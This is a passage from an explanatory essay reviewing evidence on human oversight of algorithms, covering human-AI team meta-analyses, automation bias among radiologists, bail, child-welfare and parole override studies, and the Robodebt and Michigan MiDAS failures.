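If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person working with AI did better than about 70% of people working without it. But on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Hardly any studies appear in both reviews, so the agreement between them is fairly strong evidence that the pattern is real.

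These averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. In both reviews, over 90% of the variation between results came from something other than chance in the sampling of participants. In the 2024 review, on decision tasks scored by accuracy, the person and machine together were more accurate than either alone in 140 of 315 results.

When people alone did better than the machine alone, the pair did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the machine was better, the pair did worse than the machine (g = −0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore advice. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make automation safe by adding a human, because automation is most tempting where the machine is already better.

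The effect of pairing people with machines also depended on the task. It was negative when people chose between options or gave a number (−0.27), while the estimate for creating something, such as a text or an image, was positive (+0.19) but based on too few results to rule out zero. Explaining the machine's answer or showing its confidence level made no significant difference.

In the update, AI again helped people most when it performed better than they did. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less than other participants. Unlike in 2024, explanations were associated with larger gains over humans working alone. The researchers treat these patterns as exploratory because the experiments differed in many ways at once.

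The update relies on AI agents to find papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different company check another 30. That model's decisions matched 90% of the agents' screening decisions and 83% of their decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong numbers. But two models can make the same mistakes, and these checks were too small to show how many eligible papers the agents missed. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of its evidence probably concerns models that newer ones outperform.

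The comparison with the better partner is less reliable than the comparison with the human alone, because fewer than a tenth of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20.

### Hotel reviews and birds

In two experiments in the 2024 review, the same kind of advice produced opposite results. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023) asked online workers either to spot fake hotel reviews or identify birds in photographs, with about 25 people in each condition.

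| | Human alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The "machine" was a set of answers the researchers had prepared. They told participants it was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 22 of the 30 items. It got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only 40% of one group of five and 20% of another. The results for the pairs in the table come from participants who also saw a warning on those ten items, such as a note that the machine was only 20% accurate on that type. Without the warnings, the machine's advice made no significant difference to overall accuracy in either task.

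In the bird task, one of the difficult groups was two similar woodpeckers. People could tell them apart fairly well unaided and did worse when they saw the machine's wrong answers. They recovered when warned to be suspicious, because they could rely on their own knowledge.

In the hotel task, people were barely better than chance, so a warning gave them a reason to doubt the machine but no better answer. The warnings didn't significantly improve accuracy on the reviews they applied to. But a review is either real or fake, so if the machine is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the machine on ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on those with warnings would have scored 87%, easily beating the machine.

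Suppose adding a human changed the error rate in benefit reviews as much as it did in the hotel task, and use the earlier formula's figures of $5,000 per error and $20 a case for staff time. The pair's extra errors would cost $200 a case, so participation would have to be worth at least $220 to justify keeping the human. If the change matched the bird task instead, keeping the human would save $830 a case after staff time, and the agency should do so even if participation had no value in itself.

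### Automation bias

Professionals follow bad advice too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

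| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists also disagreed with about a fifth of the correct suggestions. If these rates held across the 40 later images, the inexperienced group would have got about 62% right and the very experienced group about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have got 70% right.

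*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to hospitals, partly because the system was simulated. A real tool should also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. That would give radiologists fewer bad suggestions, though they might be more likely to follow each one.

In a later experiment, ten readers judged 60 mammography cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the study, which researchers led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. On cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often. Among healthy cases on which the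 tool raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared 39%, up from 21% without it. The researchers chose a set of cases in which the tool missed 14 of 40 cancers, so the experiment measures the effect of a miss, not how often the tool misses cancers.

False alarms can mislead people as well. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of certain brain scans as unremarkable when reading unaided, but only 23% when software wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers' ratings of these scans didn't change. The study had only nine readers, so the contrast between the groups is tentative.

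AI advice can still make radiologists more accurate overall. *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, from the Radiological Society of North America, reports an experiment in which 12 radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support than without it. An advisor that is usually right can raise average accuracy even if people copy its mistakes. Those copied mistakes harm patients whose cancer a radiologist would have found unaided.

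People also ignore good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92%.

### Why better machines get less checking

People may check a machine less when it is more accurate. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

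The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues call this the control problem. They build on the work of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automation leaves people to monitor a system, a job they do badly. Even highly motivated people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. People may also be unable to follow how the machine decides, and the skills they would need to take over fade without practice. Zerilli and colleagues concentrate on another difficulty, that people come to assume a reliable system is always right.

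An invented example shows why this can make a better machine dangerous. Assume that the reviewer never spoils a correct answer.

| Machine's error rate | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 4% |
| 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 0% | 1% |

Cutting the machine's error rate from 10% to 5% makes the results slightly worse, because the reviewer has almost stopped checking. At 1%, the reviewer catches nothing, but the results are the best of the three. Zerilli and colleagues therefore argue that agencies generally shouldn't use a tool for high-stakes decisions unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert. The main exception is a tool so plainly imperfect that people keep thinking for themselves, as with some scores for the risk of reoffending. They urge caution even then, because the tool may gradually improve until people stop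 questioning it.

Much of their evidence comes from aviation, driving and industrial control, where an operator watches a continuous process. A caseworker who opens one file at a time may behave differently, although the mammography experiments suggest the problem also occurs when people judge cases one by one. They also cite research in which experts were as prone to complacency as novices, whereas experience gave Dratsch's radiologists some protection.

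If a machine passes the test in their rule, a human reviewer will rarely catch its errors and so will add little accuracy. The case for keeping the reviewer then has to rest mainly on something else, such as the value of a hearing. Like the earlier formula, the rule works only where someone can measure error rates. An average error rate can also hide a group of cases on which the machine does badly, and an inattentive reviewer is unlikely to notice this.

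An agency may be able to keep reviewers alert by inserting deliberate errors and checking whether the reviewers catch them, though Zerilli and colleagues want more research before recommending this generally. Adding a second reviewer is less promising, because people who share a monitoring task tend to put in less effort.

### Dividing the work

In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the answers. An alternative is to give each the part it does better. Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate tasks in advance:

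- **Assessing patients.** Physical therapists reviewed a program's analysis of a patient and gave it feedback on particular features, and the program then made the assessment. Together they were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the program.
- **Classifying images.** A model kept the images on which it was more confident than it expected a person to be, and passed on the rest. The combination was 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the model, so a version of the referral rules described earlier worked in practice.
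- **Summarizing posts.** An AI wrote a draft and a person edited it. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's 4.7 but below the 5.8 that people achieved by writing their own.

Three experiments are too few to be conclusive, but the 2026 update also found that pairs did better when they divided the work. In the therapists' experiment, the machine made the final decision, which shows that a human can improve a decision by giving the machine information, even without the power to overrule it.

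People and machines can also divide work by outcome. In 2018 New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about two million injury claims a year, was preparing software that could accept a straightforward claim but never decline one. Staff would decide everything else. Since the agency accepts about 96% of claims, this could save staff a great deal of time. The agency would still need to check a sample of accepted claims for errors, since people rarely appeal against a payment.

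### Learning when to trust the machine

People may also need practice with a machine before they can use it well. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that the typical experiment had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

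Compared with the better partner alone, pairs with feedback had an estimated g of 0.12, and pairs without it had −0.17. When the machine also explained its answers, the estimates were 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Unless people can find out whether the advice was good, an explanation may only make it more persuasive. However, the estimates with feedback are too uncertain to rule out zero. No experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies that provided it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

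Where feedback does help, it will be easier to provide to radiologists than to judges who decide on bail.

A carefully designed team of a person and a machine can do better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an ordering algorithm passed its recommendation to a language model, which advised a person managing stock. This team scored about 10% higher than the better of two smaller teams, a person with the algorithm and the language model with the algorithm. In stock control, though, everyone involved can agree on what a good result is.

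### What laboratory tasks leave out

Cabrera et al. paid participants $2 for a 15-minute task, with no bonus for accuracy, and misidentifying a bird had no serious consequences. Higher stakes could make people check more carefully, but they could also make an official more likely to stick with the machine's answer, because a mistake is easier to defend when the software made it too.

The effect of accountability outside the laboratory is also uncertain. Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that Dratsch recommends making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions. But an official may have to answer to a manager for speed as well as accuracy, and may have many more files waiting.

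Experiments also tend to count all errors equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a human who lowers average accuracy may still be worth keeping if that person prevents rare but very serious mistakes. A test with 30 items per person is unlikely to contain any such mistakes.

Experiments usually leave out the people whom a decision affects. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase "human in the loop" can make a system sound safe without any evidence that the human has an effect, and call for studies of real workplaces that include the people affected. In a typical experiment, the human sees the same image or file as the machine and acts as a second reader. A caseworker can also telephone a claimant and learn something that was never in the file. Most laboratory tasks don't allow this, so they can't show how much accuracy an agency would lose if its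 caseworkers could no longer do it.

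## Field studies of officials who can overrule an algorithm

Field studies can follow officials whose mistakes have real consequences. Several American courts and agencies give officials an algorithm's advice but let them overrule it, so researchers can check whether overruling it makes decisions more accurate.

### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

The most detailed field study, published by Angelova and colleagues in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, examines bail overrides in 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report that scored the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and recommended release or detention. Judges jailed 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

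Counting these disagreements doesn't show who was right, because some judges simply want to release more people than others do. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

1. For a judge who releases 84.5% of defendants, they found the score cut-off at which the algorithm would release the same share.
2. They then needed to know how many people below that cut-off would miss court or get arrested again if all of them went free. Court records don't show this, because judges jailed some of them.
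3. Differences between judges filled the gap. Judges worked rotating shifts, so chance largely determined who saw which defendant. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for people below the cut-off against the misconduct rate of those released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.
4. For this cut-off, the line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8%. If the judge's released defendants had a rate of 16%, the judge's choices added 2.2 percentage points.

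On average, the judges' choices added 2.4 points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and 10% did better. The researchers estimated that 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, though the margin of error runs from about 40% to nearly all judges.

Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. If the judges had released everybody, an estimated 14.7% would have done so. There would still have been more incidents in total, roughly 15 per 100 defendants instead of 13, because more people would have been free.

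The extended line is the weakest part of the method. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and then assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The judges also did not seem to be pursuing some other aim. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime, weighted each offense by its cost to society, or looked separately at defendants of different races and ages.

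Angelova and colleagues estimate that the extra misconduct costs about $2.8 million a year, using the lowest available figure for each type of offense. That is roughly $250 a case. Ignoring staff time, the earlier formula implies that the average judge's freedom to override would have to be worth at least that much for reasons other than accuracy.

### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores. Experience, gender, race, party and a law degree made no significant difference to whether a judge was among the better ones. Police work was the only background that did, and former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group.

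The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the algorithm didn't have. To test this, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost equally well. The better judges outperformed their model, so whatever else they considered was helping them. The other judges did worse than their model, so they would have made better decisions by consistently applying their usual approach to the facts the algorithm had.

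The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which did much to predict misconduct. They were also more likely to release people whose reports noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. They relied more on money bail, whereas the better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug or alcohol problems. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones gave more weight to race.

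Weaker judges also overreacted to bad news. Sometimes a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case gave the judge almost no information about the next defendants, and a different judge had usually released the person. Yet the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants.

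Letting only the better judges override the algorithm would clearly be an improvement, but a court would struggle to identify them. The study does provide good evidence that some judges are better than others. If a judge's early cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's, the rate in later cases was on average 0.69 points above it. But even with about 600 cases for the average judge, the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rely on, so they are a weak basis for taking the power to override away from a particular judge.

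### The Dane County trial

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to favor human decision-makers. The county uses the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court, be arrested again, or be arrested again for violence. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go without paying anything. For two and a half years, the court provided the assessment in a randomly chosen half of eligible cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

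Random assignment offers a neat way around the problem that nobody knows what people would have done under a different decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants:

| | Signature bonds | Later offend | Do not offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the score | 750 | 150 | 600 |
| Judge with the score | 740 | 145 | 595 |

Because the two groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. If the judge releases five fewer of these people when given the score, five more must have received cash bail. Similarly, if the judge releases five fewer people who would not have offended, five more of them must have received cash bail unnecessarily. The score would then have prevented five errors of one kind and caused five of the other, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. The researchers can work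 this out without knowing the total number of errors in either group.

In the real trial, the score changed few decisions. Judges' decisions matched its recommendation in 69.9% of cases where the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% of cases where the judge had. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy.

Decisions based on the score alone would have been worse than the judge's. No defendant in the trial had such a decision, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results the score could have had. The uncertainty comes from the fewer than one in ten cases in which the score recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail. Relying on the score alone would still clearly have led to unnecessary cash bail more often. The score recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while judges who hadn't seen it set cash bail for 25%.

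Whether the judge or the score is preferable also depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the 2024 draft of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues report that the judge is preferable if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses court. For new violent crime, the judge is preferable even if unnecessary cash bail is only about a third as bad as the crime. Below those ratios, the data don't show which is preferable, and they don't favor the score at any ratio the researchers tried.

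### How both studies can be right

The two cities used different tools and had different judges, which might be enough to explain the results. But the studies also tested different things. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they tested whether the algorithm or the judge was better at ranking defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the score with the cut-off the county used, which was harsher than the judges.

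A score can pass the first test but fail the second. Suppose 18 of 100 defendants would miss court if released. The numbers are again invented, except for the shares who get cash bail, which resemble Dane County's.

| Who decides | Cash bail | Unnecessary cash bail | Released and miss court | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 18 | 11 | 29 |
| Score, at its own cut-off | 36 | 25 | 7 | 32 |
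| Score, at the judge's rate | 25 | 16 | 9 | 25 |

A score can rank defendants better than a judge does and still be less accurate overall because its cut-off is too strict. Nobody has shown that this happened in Dane County. If it did, the county could make the tool more accurate by moving the cut-off, without improving the score itself.

Other field studies mostly find small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They found no sign that judges rely too much on the scores, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. Automation bias was strong among radiologists in experiments, but it doesn't seem to be the main problem in these courts. Judges often ignore the advice, and most of the judges Angelova and colleagues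 studied were wrong to ignore it.

### When a recommendation provides cover

An algorithm's recommendation can also change an official's decision without adding any information. Kentucky judges were already receiving a prediction of each defendant's risk when a state policy in June 2011 added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- or moderate-risk defendants. High-risk defendants got no such recommendation, so they serve as a comparison group. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

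Some of that increase might have come from the predictions, because the policy also required judges to consider them and some judges had not done so before. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the predictions in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the cases in which they had not, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with minor offenses who had no risk factors, for whom the prediction could hardly have mattered.

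Albright argues that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since judges may also have taken the policy as a sign of what the state wanted. Either way, choosing what a tool recommends at each level of risk is a policy decision, even if officials can ignore the recommendation.

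The fear of blame may also explain why some bail judges follow an algorithm more closely before elections. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct changed little.

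This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that democratic accountability will make officials more accurate. Voters can learn about a released defendant who commits a crime, but they never learn which jailed defendants would have stayed out of trouble. Elections therefore give judges a reason to avoid releasing people who will commit crimes, even if that means jailing more people who would not. Audits of both kinds of error might work better, as might accountability for overall accuracy, which reduced automation bias in Skitka's experiments.

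Elections might still be a good way for the public to choose how strict bail should be. If voters want more high-risk defendants in jail, a judge who jails more of them is doing what they want. But a change that disappears after the election is a poor way to carry out any policy, and it means two people with the same record can be treated differently because of the date. A published cut-off would at least apply all year, and voters could ask their representatives to change it.

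### Child-welfare workers who noticed bad scores

Human judgment has a better record in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county to report possible child abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, workers have had a score from 1 to 20 that uses county records to estimate the risk that the child will later be removed from home. At the highest scores, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception.

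For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They recalculated the scores and compared workers' decisions when the displayed score was right and when it was wrong. Workers were less likely to follow a wrong score, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers had not been told about the fault, so something else about the case must have made them doubt the score.

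A second study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, examined four years of decisions. The gap between the shares of Black and white children the county investigated was 9 percentage points with workers deciding, and would have been 20 points if the county had followed the algorithm alone. Workers told the researchers that they considered the whole situation and made allowances for what the tool left out. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean more accurate decisions, and the study's results on accuracy were less clear.

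One likely reason these workers did better than most bail judges is that they had more information. They had talked to the caller or read the allegations, and they could look up the family's history, while the score came from records alone. A score of 19 for a family with a trivial complaint and no history would look odd. The errors were also easier for people to notice, because a faulty calculation can produce a number that makes no sense. A bail judge who overrides a working algorithm has to find a person whose risk differs from that of other people with the same record.

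### Closer supervision on parole

Parole officers in Georgia also depart from a risk score, but they decide how closely to supervise people who are already free. The tool recommends standard supervision for scores of 1 to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialized supervision for 9 or 10. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied people released between 2013 and 2015. In 8,352 cases with scores near a boundary between levels, officers chose closer supervision than recommended 15% of the time and lighter supervision 11% of the time.

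| Officer's choice | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|
| Followed the tool | 62% |
| Closer supervision | 55% |
| Lighter supervision | 63% |

These raw figures could be misleading because officers may have chosen different kinds of people for each supervision level. Assamidanov and Powell therefore used the random assignment of parolees to officers, some of whom override the algorithm more often than others. They found that closer supervision reduced new arrests and that lighter supervision had no significant effect.

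They take this as a sign that officers notice things the algorithm misses. But it may only show that supervision works, in which case extra supervision would reduce arrests even if officers chose people at random. A fairer test would compare these results with those from giving the same amount of extra supervision to the people the algorithm ranked next, which is essentially what Angelova and colleagues did for bail. The finding about lighter supervision is more useful to an agency with too few officers, because it suggests that some people can do without the extra supervision.

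### Green's objections to human oversight

These mixed results are a problem for laws that rely on an official to catch a machine's mistakes. Green's survey of oversight policies found three approaches. Some policies restrict "solely" automated decisions, as described earlier, others stress that the official may depart from the advice, and the strictest require the human's contribution to be "meaningful". Green has two objections to all three approaches.

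The first objection is that people can't reliably do what the policies ask. The bail study and the lack of improvement in Dane County support this. Allegheny County and the best tenth of bail judges are exceptions, so the objection is better as a warning against assuming that oversight works than as a claim that it never does.

Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm. Officials and the public feel safer than they should, and when something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it. In Kentucky, the blame seems to have moved the other way, from the judge to the recommendation. Both can happen at once. A judge can point out that the tool recommended release, and the tool's designers can reply that the judge was free to refuse, so the person harmed may find that nobody accepts responsibility.

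Green's alternative shifts the burden of proof to the agency, which must justify a system and win public approval before using it. If an algorithm violates people's rights or doesn't suit the decision, adding a human reviewer can't make it acceptable. If the agency plans to have officials use the algorithm's advice, it must also show that the advice improves their decisions.

Dane County came unusually close to producing such evidence, since few governments run a randomized trial of a tool they are already interested in, but it acted in the wrong order. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would provide the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the trial's results in January 2024, according to its *2024 Year in Review*. Green's rule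 would have required the county to wait for those results, and to find another justification for the tool if it didn't make judges more accurate.

Judges don't have to prove that they predict well before they set bail, so the rule could preserve a worse system for years by requiring proof only for the algorithm. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges with the algorithm's advice did worse than the algorithm would have done alone. An agency that wants a fair comparison should test the existing process by the same standard and publish both results.

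### Being heard by the official

A judge's freedom to override an algorithm is different from a defendant's chance to be heard. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing began. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, typically for less than five minutes, and the judge generally asked no questions. The 90% figure therefore describes what most judges do with a written report, and is not evidence that listening to defendants makes decisions worse.

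Listening to defendants might well improve judges' decisions. The better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and a defendant could tell a judge about all three. A court could test this by requiring judges to speak to the defendant before deciding in some randomly chosen cases, then comparing the errors with those in other cases. It could also ask defendants in both groups whether they felt fairly treated. None of these field studies did either, so although they can measure how an official's discretion affects errors, they can't show the value of the defendant's participation.

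People sometimes lose their chance to take part in a decision before a judge is involved. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia, where an officer interviews defendants in jail to complete the risk score. The officer decides, for example, whether irregular work or caring for a relative counts as employment. Some officers admitted changing scores without leaving a record, so part of what appears to be the algorithm's output is the officers' own judgment.

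Pretrial officers in one Virginia jurisdiction suspected that jail staff were falsely reporting that defendants had declined the interview because the staff didn't want to arrange it. A public defender told Riley that when someone is noted as not cooperating, the court uses it against them. A defendant could therefore look uncooperative to the judge without ever having been offered the interview.

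## Systems that decided without a human

A bail judge or parole officer can overrule a risk score before it affects anybody. Some governments have removed this human check from decisions they make in large numbers. The best-known of these systems failed disastrously, but several others have worked well enough to attract little attention.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. The tax office records the total that each employer paid the person over a year. From 2015, a government scheme that became known as Robodebt compared these totals with the earnings people had declared, to find those who had declared too little. If someone's figures didn't match and they sent no other evidence, the system spread the annual total evenly over the year and treated the result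 as what they had earned each fortnight.

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar someone earns above A$100. A woman works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job, claims the benefit for the other half and correctly declares that she is earning nothing. Her annual earnings are A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. (All these figures are invented.)

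| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | Earned A$2,000, no benefit | Earned A$1,000, no benefit |
| 13 fortnights out of work | Earned nothing, entitled to A$500 | Earned A$1,000, entitled to A$50 |
| Debt | Nothing | 13 × A$450 = A$5,850 |

The same tax record also fits a man who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, claimed the benefit for half the year and hid his wages. He really would owe A$5,850. Payslips would distinguish the two cases, but the annual total is the same in both.

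Averaging is accurate for people whose earnings are steady all year. As the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford explained in The Conversation, people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students were especially likely to get a false debt, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The method was therefore least accurate for people who move on and off benefits.

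Before Robodebt, staff who found a mismatch usually investigated it and could ask an employer for payslips. They sometimes averaged income, but mostly as a last resort. Under Robodebt, people had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held years earlier, because the checks went back to the 2010–11 financial year. The government had been checking about 20,000 cases a year, and at the scheme's peak it sent about 20,000 letters a week. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the first letters didn't include the phone number of the team that dealt with the debts.

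The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023), an average of about A$2,000 each. It had demanded A$1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and in 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement, mostly refunds and cancelled debts.

In July 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism" that was "neither fair nor legal", according to Information Age. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, had expected to find out how such an unreliable method became government policy. In the preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions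 about the scheme's legality. It also heard from the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Many people who appealed their debts won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous decisions by the first tier of the appeals tribunal rejected income averaging, but the scheme continued until 2019. The tribunal didn't publish those decisions, and they settled only individual debts while the system sent thousands more letters based on the same mistake. The department didn't challenge the decisions at the next tier, where a loss would have been published and hard to ignore.

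Robodebt's arithmetic was correct and people had chosen its rule, so it is not evidence that machines judge worse than people. An official applying the rule by hand would have produced the same false debts more slowly, but one who had to ask for payslips would have discovered that many of the debts weren't real. Automation made it practical to skip asking for payslips, which was the only check that could tell honest claimants from dishonest ones.

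### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency automated accusations of fraud with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state introduced in 2013. Steve Gray, a law professor who helped unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that the system replaced the human adjudicators.

MiDAS sent people a questionnaire when their records seemed inconsistent. Many had stopped claiming by then and no longer checked the online account where the questionnaire arrived. If they didn't reply in time, the system could find that they had committed fraud, and they then had to repay the money plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. In some cases MiDAS also spread earnings over a whole quarter, a mistake similar to Robodebt's.

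MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of those the computer had decided alone were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state auditor had already found that only 8% of fraud findings survived an appeal, as Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports. People who appeal are more likely than others to be innocent, so the auditor's figure would be weak evidence by itself, but the state's review makes it much more convincing.

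Neither figure is an error rate for all unemployment claims. MiDAS also processed claims in which it found no fraud, and a system can classify nearly all of those correctly even if most of its fraud findings are wrong.

Part of the fault was technical. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a problem with importing data, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed. But fraud also requires intent, and failing to answer a questionnaire is very poor evidence of intent, since a person who doesn't respond may have no good answer or may never have seen the questions.

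The agency said in the fall of 2015 that employees would start double-checking the findings. A fuller review, reported by Robert Charette in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, found that 85% of 40,195 findings by the algorithm alone were wrong, compared with 44% of 22,589 findings in which a person had played some part. The gap suggests that human checking might help, but the people may have handled different kinds of cases, so it isn't a clean measure of their effect. Even with a person involved, the error rate was too high to justify accusing anyone.

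The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency failed to give people proper notice of the accusations against them, so they could not appeal in time. According to FOX 17 (2016), the auditor called for the agency to explain better why it was accusing them.

### Dutch officials who did not prevent the harm

The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits for more than a decade, even though officials reviewed individual cases. Some parents lost their homes or marriages, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

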